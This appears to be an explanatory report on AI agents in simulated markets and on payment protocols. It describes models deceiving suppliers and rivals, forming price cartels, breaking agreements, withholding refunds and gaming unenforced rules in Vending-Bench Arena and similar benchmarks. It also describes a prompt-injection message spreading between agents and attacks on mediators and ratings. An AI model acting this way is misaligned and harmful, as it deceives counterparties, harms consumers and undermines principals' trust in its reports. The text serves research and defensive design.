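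A claim that 10,000 people bought a product can be useful if it is true, so an agent isn't necessarily wrong to pay more because of it. But if the agent can't check the claim, a seller can collect the same premium for a false one. Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, with GPT-4o as their reference. Their method could also measure first-proposal bias by finding how much more a business can charge when it replies first.

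Prompt injection can also spread beyond one purchase. Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. A single malicious message passed from agent to agent and collected private data from all six agents in the test group.

### Newer models and sellers that exaggerate unprompted

Magentic Marketplace tested models from 2025 or earlier, and no rerun with 2026 models is known. Its results for individual models are probably out of date, especially those for prompt injection, which varied widely between models. Newer studies of related problems in other markets have had mixed results.

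*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers that nobody had told to deceive. Ten real data-collection tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten competed to answer questions about Instagram accounts. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description, and the agent's only instruction was to get the tool chosen more often. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions, in a new random order for every question. The researchers had already run every tool on every product and account, so they knew which tools could answer.

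With all five seller models, descriptions promised more and more data over time, including data that the tool usually failed to return. Under four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did as well as before. But sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended up with Amazon descriptions that each made an average of 4.7 claims contradicting the sample output the seller had seen, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. These sellers also copied the wording of popular competitors until the descriptions looked alike.

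When every seller made the same claims, buyers chose by position in the list. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89 per cent to about 30, close to the 28 per cent they would have achieved by picking a tool at random. On Instagram it fell from 77 to 40 per cent. Shuffling the list therefore can't solve the problem. It stopped any one seller from always holding the top position, but buyers still often ended up with tools that couldn't do the job.

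The test was harder on buyers than most real markets would be, because they had no reviews and couldn't try a tool before choosing it. They also couldn't ask questions, which buyers in Magentic Marketplace can do. Still, two strong buyer models couldn't make up for dishonest descriptions, so a principal's safety may depend partly on which model the sellers use.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers in a simulated second-hand market where 100 agents traded items taken from eBay listings. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each ran 20 of the agents in turn. Even with ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer.

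Under those instructions, 15.4 per cent of the tested sellers' agreed deals were confirmed even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. When agents were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4 per cent on average and to 55.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent per simulated week, mostly because sellers sold items they had never had.

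Some of this is easy to prevent. The platform in BazaarBench doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so a seller can accept several offers for one phone. A real platform could mark the phone as taken after the seller accepts the first offer, but it would have much more trouble discovering that the phone was scratched or that the seller had never owned one.

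## Vending-Bench Arena and broken agreements between rival agents

Sellers can mislead one another as well as their customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, language-model agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They often agree on prices, and some then break the agreements.

### The simulated business

Vending-Bench Arena grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which tested whether a single agent could run a simple business for a long time without losing track of what it was doing. Every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules.

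Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The agent is told in its prompt to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that only its balance after a year counts.

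In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Manthorpe (2026) quotes a blunter instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". The prompt for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, notes on the model's safety tests.

Agents in the arena can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that in the July round, the agents knew their rivals were AI agents but saw only human pseudonyms. There were only five games in the June round, six in July and four in September, so one unusual game can change a round's results a lot.

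### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Claude also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it when the subject came up months later. When rivals were desperate for stock, it sold them KitKats and Snickers at a considerable markup. The bad advice exploited the rivals' trust. It is less clear whether the markup was exploitation, because the rivals could see the price and agreed to it, like the captain in Locke's example who needed an anchor.

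OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later made more money than Opus 4.7 in the arena. Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded everyone, although Andon found that it did take part in price cartels.

Opus 4.8 was more honest than earlier Claude models but much easier to cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high, and it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the arena. Andon found no deception by Opus 4.8, but the model still joined cartels, less often than its predecessors did. After one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent, and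 it often threatened a price war against agents that charged less than agreed.

Forgetting is a likelier explanation for Opus 4.8's gullibility than honesty. The model did much better when Andon lowered its reasoning setting. Andon suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's limited working memory, so it had to summarise its past more often and forgot more. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, never lied in Andon's tests, yet it has the highest score for running a vending machine alone, about $15,500.

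Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price fixing in five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did, even though it had joined cartels in the earlier round. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It still finished last in the arena.

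### A price floor of $2.15

The clearest false promise came in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol played against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out within days at a profit. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the lower price the next day.

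One cent can matter this much because customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose the three machines together sell 30 bottles a day at any of the prices below, all customers go to the cheapest machine, and machines with equal prices share the sales. The bottle prices of $1.50, $2.14 and $2.15 come from the July game, but the sales figures and the competitive price of $1.55 are illustrative.

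| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.55 (ordinary competition) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| All keep to $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Sol charges $2.14, rivals charge $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

Sol could have undercut its rivals by a cent without promising anything. If they were charging $1.55, it would have earned $1.20 that day. By making the promise, Sol gets them to raise their prices first, and undercutting them then earns it $19.20.

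Sol gains $18.70 compared with ordinary competition. Of that, $17.70 comes from customers who pay 59 cents more per bottle, and only $1 comes from the two rivals. The rivals would lose more if they had bought extra stock, expecting to sell out.

Matching the lower price barely punishes Sol. Sol earned an extra $12.70 on the first day and afterwards earns only 10 cents a day less than if everyone had kept the agreement, so it would take 127 days to lose that gain. If the rivals went back to $1.55, Sol would lose $6 a day and wipe out its gain within three days. But each rival would also earn about $6 a day less than by charging $2.14 or $2.15, and threatening to return to $1.55 would not work in the last days of the year, when there is no time left to do it.

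The rivals' best protection would have been to ignore the promise and keep their prices unchanged until Sol had raised its own. Noticing the price cut sooner would also have helped, since Sol's advantage lasted only until the others responded.

### Eleven broken agreements, and then none

In the six July games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Inc. Russia. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game. It negotiated price floors while planning to undercut them on its most profitable items, and offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they charged the retail prices it specified.

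The counts are only a rough guide to which agent was least trustworthy, because they don't show how many agreements each agent made, and an agent that makes more has more to break. An agent may also break a promise it meant to keep. Opus 5 broke the $2.15 floor too when it matched Sol's price, so some of its 11 breaches may have been retaliation, if Andon counted such cases.

Opus 5 broke the most agreements and finished second. Sol ended with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. The $11,182 that some press reports give as Opus 5's winning balance is its average when running a machine alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games and Sol paid $655. The gap between the top two is too small, over so few games, to show whether cheating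 helped or hurt.

By September the cartels had disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on four games between these three models in which none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and xAI's Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three did better than the July winner, so an agent evidently doesn't need a cartel to make money in the arena, though newer models might have earned more anyway.

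The three models were less honest with suppliers. In a run without rivals, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched that price. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. To exclude honest mistakes, Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses to fix prices will also bargain honestly.

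### A complaint channel that never acted

The July agents could report each other to simulated management. After Sol cut its price, Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but said it wouldn't report Sol, because it regarded the price cut as competition rather than fraud. This detail comes from Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article. When Opus 5 then matched the price, Sol complained to management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management sent everyone the same automatic reply, "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon", and never intervened.

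Believing complaints without checking them would have been worse than ignoring them, because management would have punished Opus 5 for breaking an agreement that Sol had broken first. Management would have needed to check the emails and the dates of the price changes to see which agent broke the agreement first.

It would also have had to decide whether the agreement deserved enforcement. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Enforcing the $2.15 floor would have protected the rivals from Sol, but customers would have kept paying the cartel's price. A better rule would punish the price fixing and allow the undercutting. The reputation systems, warranties and mediators in the next section are better suited to promises to deliver goods that a rival has paid for.

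Andon's transcripts give some idea of how agents respond to rules that nobody enforces. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it was "probably against the rules". At other times it considered whether a rival might report it, decided that coordinating prices was allowed and went ahead. Andon thinks it refused out of fear of consequences rather than ethics. An agent like that might stop refusing once it learned that management never acts. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty.

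But Sol faced the same lack of penalties and paid $655. Without enforcement, behaviour depends on the model, and agents in the arena don't know which model they are dealing with. TechRepublic suggests putting explicit limits in an agent's instructions, and cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. Such limits would help a principal worried about its own agent's conduct, but the principal can't set them for its rivals' agents.

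### Agents that know they are in a simulation

The most serious objection to these results is that the agents may treat the test as a game. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and Andon says that Opus 4.8 was often aware of this too. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A person who bluffs at cards isn't necessarily dishonest in business, and the same could be true of a model told to maximise its score.

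Andon's researchers accept that the models knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, they also say that Vending-Bench provides individual observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models by reliability. But Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

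There are other reasons to doubt that the models saw it as only a game. An instruction to maximise a bank balance doesn't establish that everyone has agreed to be bluffed, as card players have, although "whatever it takes" comes close. Fable 5 also kept to some limits. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to induce it, which is odd if it thought that nothing in the simulation counted. In one run it called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization". Andon tentatively suggests that Fable 5 avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful.

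An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may also behave better than it would elsewhere, and Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishments the designers might have programmed. The arena could therefore overstate or understate how often agents would break agreements in a real market. Petersson's argument is a good reason to take the broken promises seriously, but it doesn't justify using 11 breaches in six games to estimate how Opus 5 would treat real competitors.

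Tests with real money would help. Andon Labs has since started one, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. One early business, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Another, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. With so little trade, the models have had few chances to cheat a real rival.

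## Reputation, warranties and mediators tested against cheating agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents could complain about broken promises, but management never acted. Three studies from 2026 tested stronger protection in simulated markets. Two added refundable deposits or a mediator, and the third mostly tried to make the agents harder to cheat.

### Cheating in a market with ratings

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers ran each version of the market five times. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and a low-quality one $2. The platform fixed the prices at $8 for high quality and $3 for low, and sellers could advertise either product as high quality. Buyers saw the advertised quality, the price, the seller's good and bad ratings and, in one version, whether the product had a warranty.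 They learned the true quality only after paying.

| True quality | Advertised as | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | $4 | $4 |
| Low | Low | $1 | $1 |
| Low | High | $6 | −$4 |

The researchers told sellers to maximise profit. They didn't tell sellers to cheat, but they did say that any quality could be advertised and showed how much a false claim would earn. With ratings alone, the sellers sold an average of 45.8 falsely advertised products per run, about 13 per cent of all sales. In a separate set of runs with ratings alone, they listed 131.6 such products per run, so 45.8 is an unreliable baseline. Sellers in those runs could also wipe their ratings and start again, which they did 10.6 times per run.

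The researchers asked sellers every round what they would do in hypothetical situations. All of them said they would sell low quality if the market were about to close. In 63.4 per cent of answers, sellers said they would take a new identity after many bad reviews, and in 43.4 per cent they said they would cheat at the start, before buyers knew anything about them. Each question had only two possible answers and described a hypothetical choice, so the answers are weaker evidence than the identity changes sellers actually made.

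A bad rating never lost a seller a sale in this market, because buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did. A seller could spend its $18 budget on nine low-quality products, sell them all as high quality and earn $54 a round. The most profitable honest plan, selling four high-quality products and one low-quality one, earned $17. The GPT-4o sellers averaged only about $12, so they were less dishonest and less profitable than they could have been.

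### When a deposit makes cheating unprofitable

In the version with warranties, a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit.

Suppose buyers challenge a false claim with probability p. The seller then expects to earn 6 − 8p from a false sale, compared with 4 from an honest one. Cheating adds $2 to the profit and risks $8, so it stops paying when

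$$8p > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{4}$$

This threshold is too low for a seller with a limited budget, who can make more low-quality products because they are cheaper. Nine false sales bring in 9(6 − 8p) on average, which is less than the $17 from selling honestly only when p is above about 51 per cent. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, since spending $1 recovers $8. If every cheated buyer does so, the seller loses $2 on each false sale.

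Mistakes by whoever checks the products also make the deposit less effective. If the checker wrongly takes the deposit in one honest sale out of ten, an honest sale earns only $3.20 on average, and the threshold for a single sale rises from 25 to 35 per cent.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely advertised products sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Honest high-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
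| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

These are large improvements, but lost deposits don't seem to have caused them. The 14 remaining false sales earned sellers $84, the full $6 each. Both totals in the warranty column are what they would be if no buyer had made a challenge. Unless the totals leave out forfeited deposits, the cheating sellers either sold without a warranty or sold to buyers who didn't challenge them.

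Sellers could easily leave off the warranty, because buyers also bought products without one. A seller that acted only on its profit calculation would have done so and kept cheating. The fall in cheating therefore probably reflects how GPT-4o responded to a market that offered warranties, and a more capable model might respond differently. The study cites an earlier experiment in which warranties also reduced cheating by language-model sellers facing human buyers, so the effect doesn't seem limited to this simulation. A principal could make the deposit matter by having ordinary software block its agent from paying the high-quality price for a product without a warranty.

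The researchers also posted bad news to the sellers. After news of higher platform fees, there were 0.0 false sales per run with warranties, compared with 7.4 with ratings alone. After news of looming debts, there were 1.0 and 9.6. Warranties helped little after news of a price war (8.0 against 9.8). The researchers attribute this to price wars reducing the profit from honest sales, but prices in the simulation were fixed, so the sellers were reacting to news of lower profits rather than an actual drop.

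### What the mediator does

A mediator can prevent some kinds of cheating instead of punishing them afterwards. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared mediation with seven other conditions in a barter market of 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent made one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or take the goods and give nothing back.

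Hostile agents that always took the goods joined at rounds 51, 101 and 151. By the end of the 200 rounds they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The mediator worked as follows:

1. Before trading began, agents proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. A rule said what to do if both sides of a trade used the mediator, and what to do if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade, split the difference between the two sides' terms, or cancel.
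2. For each trade, each side chose whether to hand its decision to the mediator, which charged no fee.
3. If both sides did and the rule was to carry out the trade, the mediator exchanged the goods simultaneously, so neither side could cheat.
4. If only one side did, the mediator controlled only that side's goods. Cancelling kept them safe, while handing them over would have let the other side take them for nothing.

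The mediator had to know the winning rule, the terms of the trade, who had delegated and whether the goods existed, and it had to be able to transfer the goods. It didn't need to know who was honest or what anyone thought the goods were worth. It never had to judge quality, because all units of a good were identical, but in a real market it often would. *BazaarBench* cites an eBay seller who mailed empty packages, and a mediator that checked only for delivery would have released the payment.

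The table gives the average honest agent's utility, added up over the rounds shown. Ng and Shen ran each condition once.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
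| Binding contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation was already ahead before any hostile agents joined, so they don't explain all of its advantage. The test also favoured mediation because the hostile agents cheated no matter how much they lost. Fines and other penalties can't deter such agents, though they might deter agents that cheat for profit.

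The mediator's design comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four simple games where everyone gains by cooperating but each player has an incentive not to. On a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 100 (everybody does), players averaged 7 without any special rules, 23 to 32 with reputation, 70 with mediation and 80 with contracts. In both studies mediation worked well and reputation worked poorly, but the results for contracts differed.

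The work of making contracts probably explains much of the disagreement. In the barter market, agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages. They also breached 21 per cent of the contracts that came due. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues' players voted on one contract and then played a single game.

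CoopEval also suggests that GPT-4o may not show how newer models would behave as sellers. Without special rules, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the newer models almost never did. In a market with only ratings, newer models might cheat far more than GPT-4o did.

### Six versions of an attack

Ng and Shen then gave the hostile agents a language model and instructed it to reduce everyone else's utility. The agents still cheated automatically in every trade they could, and the model controlled only their messages and votes. The researchers rewrote the instructions five times, based on what had failed before.

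| Version | Main method | Change in honest agents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic sabotage | +14.0% |
| 2 | General false claims | −4.3% |
| 3 | False claims tied to real events | −6.7% |
| 4 | Targeting agents with many partners | −2.4% |
| 5 | Lying to both sides of a partnership | −2.4% |
| 6 | Uncheckable accusations and bait offers | −13.3% |

In the sixth version, a hostile agent might remind its target of a real trade with a partner, agree that the trade was fair, and then claim that the partner was saving its best deals for someone else. The target could check the trade but not whether the partner was holding back. Hostile agents also made attractive offers to waste the target's time and goods. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 per cent. The mediator could make a trade safe only after both agents had agreed to it, so it couldn't help when suspicion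 kept them from agreeing.

Honest agents still gained 1,350 in total, more than the 1,209 they had gained with messages alone against the simpler hostile agents. Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken". But they didn't try the sixth version against any other rule, so its ranking could change. They ran each version only once, so the first version's 14 per cent increase and the 13.3 per cent loss could both be partly luck.

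### A biased or captured mediator

Hostile agents in the sixth version were also instructed to vote for a mediator that carries out trades without protecting its users. They could not, because the vote took place in round 1 and they arrived in round 51. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when hostile agents choose the mediator's rule.

Even an impartial rule can favour one side. If a mediator always splits the difference, a buyer willing to pay $60 can offer $20 to a seller asking $60 and get the goods for $40. A learned agent could easily discover this tactic.

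*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, discusses evaluators that decide whether a seller's work is good enough to release the buyer's payment. A seller might bribe the evaluator, secretly run it, or flood the pool of candidates with its own evaluators. *SoK* suggests choosing committees of evaluators at random and making evaluators post a bond that they lose for misconduct.

The earlier calculation also applies to evaluators. The seller of nine false products earns $54 a round instead of $17, so it could pay an evaluator up to $37 a round to reject every complaint. A $200 bond would deter an evaluator offered the full $37 only if the evaluator expected to be caught in nearly one round in five.

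### Leaving the market or returning under a new name

Ratings discourage cheating only if the seller expects to need them later. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites a 44 per cent rise in negative feedback for eBay sellers shortly before they quit. In the paper's own tests, sellers reasoned more about deception in rounds 8 to 10 when only ratings restrained them, but not when warranties were available. A deposit can deter cheating even in the last round if the platform holds it until the buyer has inspected the product. A simultaneous exchange through a mediator doesn't depend on future trades either.

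A cheat can also stay in the market under a new name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated this in a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers over 50 steps, with three runs per setting. One operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Whenever one of these sellers fell below a reputation of 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new seller that started at 0.8. A buyer who paid $42,500 for a car advertised as mint could receive one worth $5,000.

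The buyers, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, avoided most of the fraud. The operator took less than 5 per cent of revenue with three fraudulent sellers, and 10 to 17 per cent with nine. But buyers made about six bids per step when there were nine fraudulent sellers, compared with ten when there were three. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because only three honest sellers were left.

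A platform could start newcomers at a lower score or charge them to join, though honest newcomers would suffer as well. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model why a joining fee may not be enough. If an agent handles customers' money worth v, can steal a share θ of it, forfeits a deposit equal to a share s, and pays R to start again, it gains

$$(\theta - s)v - R$$

from stealing. With θ = 0.6, s = 0.2 and R = $50, it gains $350 when it handles $1,000 and $3,950 when it handles $10,000. A better reputation brings in more money, which makes stealing more tempting as well as more costly to the agent's future business. The $50 fee soon becomes trivial, while a proportional deposit keeps pace with the money at risk. But a deposit large enough to remove the gain entirely would require an honest agent to lock up about $6,000 to handle $10,000.

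A cheat can also use false identities to improve a rating it wants to keep. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public registry for agents on blockchains. In one group of validly registered agents that offered a service, 81 per cent had feedback that the researchers traced to suspected fake identities. Where agents also had other feedback, removing the suspect entries lowered the median score by 15.9 points. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements showing that one top rating, typically costing 5.5 cents on Ethereum, could lift the median rated agent's score above 90.

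One remedy is to build ratings from payments instead of reviews. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, rate a seller by tracing payments outward from the sellers that a particular buyer already uses. New identities don't help much unless money connects them to that network. Using records of 66 million agent payments and simulated attackers, the researchers found these ratings about 23 times harder to manipulate than a standard method based on similar buyers' choices. The payments averaged only about 9 cents, so the result may not carry over to a market for used cars. (Identity checks in payment protocols, which the next section covers, could make new names harder to obtain.)

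### Training agents to resist fraud and price wars

Karten and colleagues also tried changing the buyer agents. When they told Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation, the operator's share of revenue fell by about 30 per cent in the market with six fraudulent sellers. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 per cent while the number of fraudulent sellers in training increased from three to about seven. The trained buyer was also cautious with honest sellers, buying from them at a rate of only 17 to 33 per cent.

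In the paper's other simulated market, firms went bankrupt without any fraud. Five firms sold the same product for a simulated year to consumers who each compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. Over three runs, 87 per cent of firms using Gemini 3 Flash and 67 per cent of those using GPT-5.4 went bankrupt after cutting prices below cost. No firm using Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt. Telling all five Gemini firms never to sell below cost reduced the bankruptcy rate to 7 per cent, but telling only three left it above 80 per cent. When consumers compared all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the instruction.

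Training worked better than instructions here. As the trained firms learned to hold their prices, the survival rate of untrained competitors rose from zero to 68 per cent. Karten and colleagues combine the results of both markets into one score. Training raised the model's score from 0.47 to 0.79, higher than those of the 19 other models they tested. But the score counts the market's survival as "welfare" and does not separately measure what consumers pay. A price floor can therefore score well even if it harms consumers, as the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena did.

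Karten and colleagues trained the buyer against fixed copies of the original model. They didn't test it against a seller that studies which cars the buyer accepts and changes its descriptions and prices to match, as a real fraudster could.

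## Payment and identity protocols for buying agents

Payment protocols control a buying agent's access to its principal's money, whereas the mediators in the previous section controlled the goods in a trade. The protocols also let a merchant check that somebody authorised the purchase. Technology companies and card networks have announced several of these protocols since September 2025.

### The competing protocols

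Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*. The current version is 0.2. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that works to replace passwords, said it would draw on AP2 to write a standard for agents' purchases (PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is also using Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard developed with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group writing the standard.

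OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, it connects a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout and pays through Stripe with a token that stands in for the card details. FStech's *Banks, bots and buying* reported that OpenAI also launched Instant Checkout that month, letting people buy from American Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants inside ChatGPT, and added partnerships with Walmart and PayPal in October.

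Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, has a narrower purpose, which is to let merchants tell recognised agents from unknown bots. An agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, but the signature doesn't show what the user wanted to buy. The card networks' common rules are still in draft. EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical specifications for card payments, released a draft framework for agents' purchases on 1 September and asked for comments by the end of that month.

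Adoption is hard to measure and probably still low. *Beyond the Mandate*, an August 2026 security analysis of AP2, had no public deployments to test yet. GFTN's *Agentic commerce pathways to closing the trust gap* counts at least half a dozen competing protocols and says that the platforms processing agents' purchases haven't converged on any of them. Yet UK merchants believe agents are already buying from them, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers. Some of those agents presumably fill in ordinary checkout pages without using any of these protocols.

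### A purchase with a $100 limit

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". Suppose the user would accept a red or a blue pair from either of two shops. The purchase then goes through six steps:

1. The agent drafts two authorisations, called mandates. One lists the acceptable shoes and shops. The other sets the highest price and names the card to use. Both contain the agent's public key, which lets others recognise its signature, and should contain an expiry time.
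2. The user reads the mandates on a screen that ordinary software controls, and approves them with a fingerprint, for example. The software signs them with the user's key.
3. The user leaves. When one of the shops offers the red pair at $95, it signs a checkout stating the item and the price. The agent signs a second pair of mandates, which apply only to this checkout.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the card details, checks the signatures, the shop, the card and the price. If they all comply with the user's mandate, it issues a payment token.
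5. The shop checks that the agent's mandate matches its own checkout and that the user's lists include the shoes and the shop. Its payment processor checks that the token is for this checkout.
6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The agent can choose the colour, the shop, the time and any price up to the limit, but it can't add anything else to the order because the items have to match the user's list exactly. If the user is available when the agent is ready to pay, they can approve the final checkout directly instead. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all the checks, even if the shop uses a language model to talk to customers.

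### What the signatures prevent

If the shop charged $120, the credential provider would refuse to issue a token. This is similar to the software check on an agent's price limits suggested in earlier sections, but here a separate party runs the check, so a manipulated agent can't skip it.

A thief who copies the user's mandate can't spend money with it, because spending requires a second signature that only the agent's private key can produce. The thief also can't attach the payment to a different purchase, because the payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout, a code that changes if anyone alters the checkout. The signatures also protect the shop from a customer who falsely denies authorising the order.

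These checks depend on whose keys the checkers trust. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign in place of the user. The record then shows only what that company claims the user approved, which is weaker evidence if the company's own agent made the mistake. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, asks whether a central body should set requirements for agents' identities, as already happens for banks' checks on their customers.

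The limit on total spending is weaker than the limit on each purchase. Under AP2, an agent is not supposed to reuse a mandate unless the first attempt has failed. But AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, and it lets credential providers and processors reject overlapping purchases without requiring them to. If a hijacked agent bought from both shops at once for $95 each, and nobody compared the purchases, the user would pay $190 despite a $100 limit. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that researchers have studied replayed mandates and simultaneous purchases in AP2, and that most security research has concentrated on AP2 and another protocol, x402. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol has therefore probably had less outside scrutiny.

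AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example of a budget for repeated payments appears to be in dollars. A developer who confused the two could turn a $100 budget into a $10,000 one.

### Paying $99 for a $60 item

Suppose the shop persuades the agent to pay $99 for the shoes, which normally sell for $60. The user has overpaid by $39, but the agent has acted within its mandate because the shoes and the shop are on the user's lists, the price is under the limit and every signature is valid.

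AP2 relies on limits to contain the damage from prompt injection, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent it. But a shop may not need prompt injection to exploit a buying agent, since some of the buyers in earlier experiments bargained badly without it.

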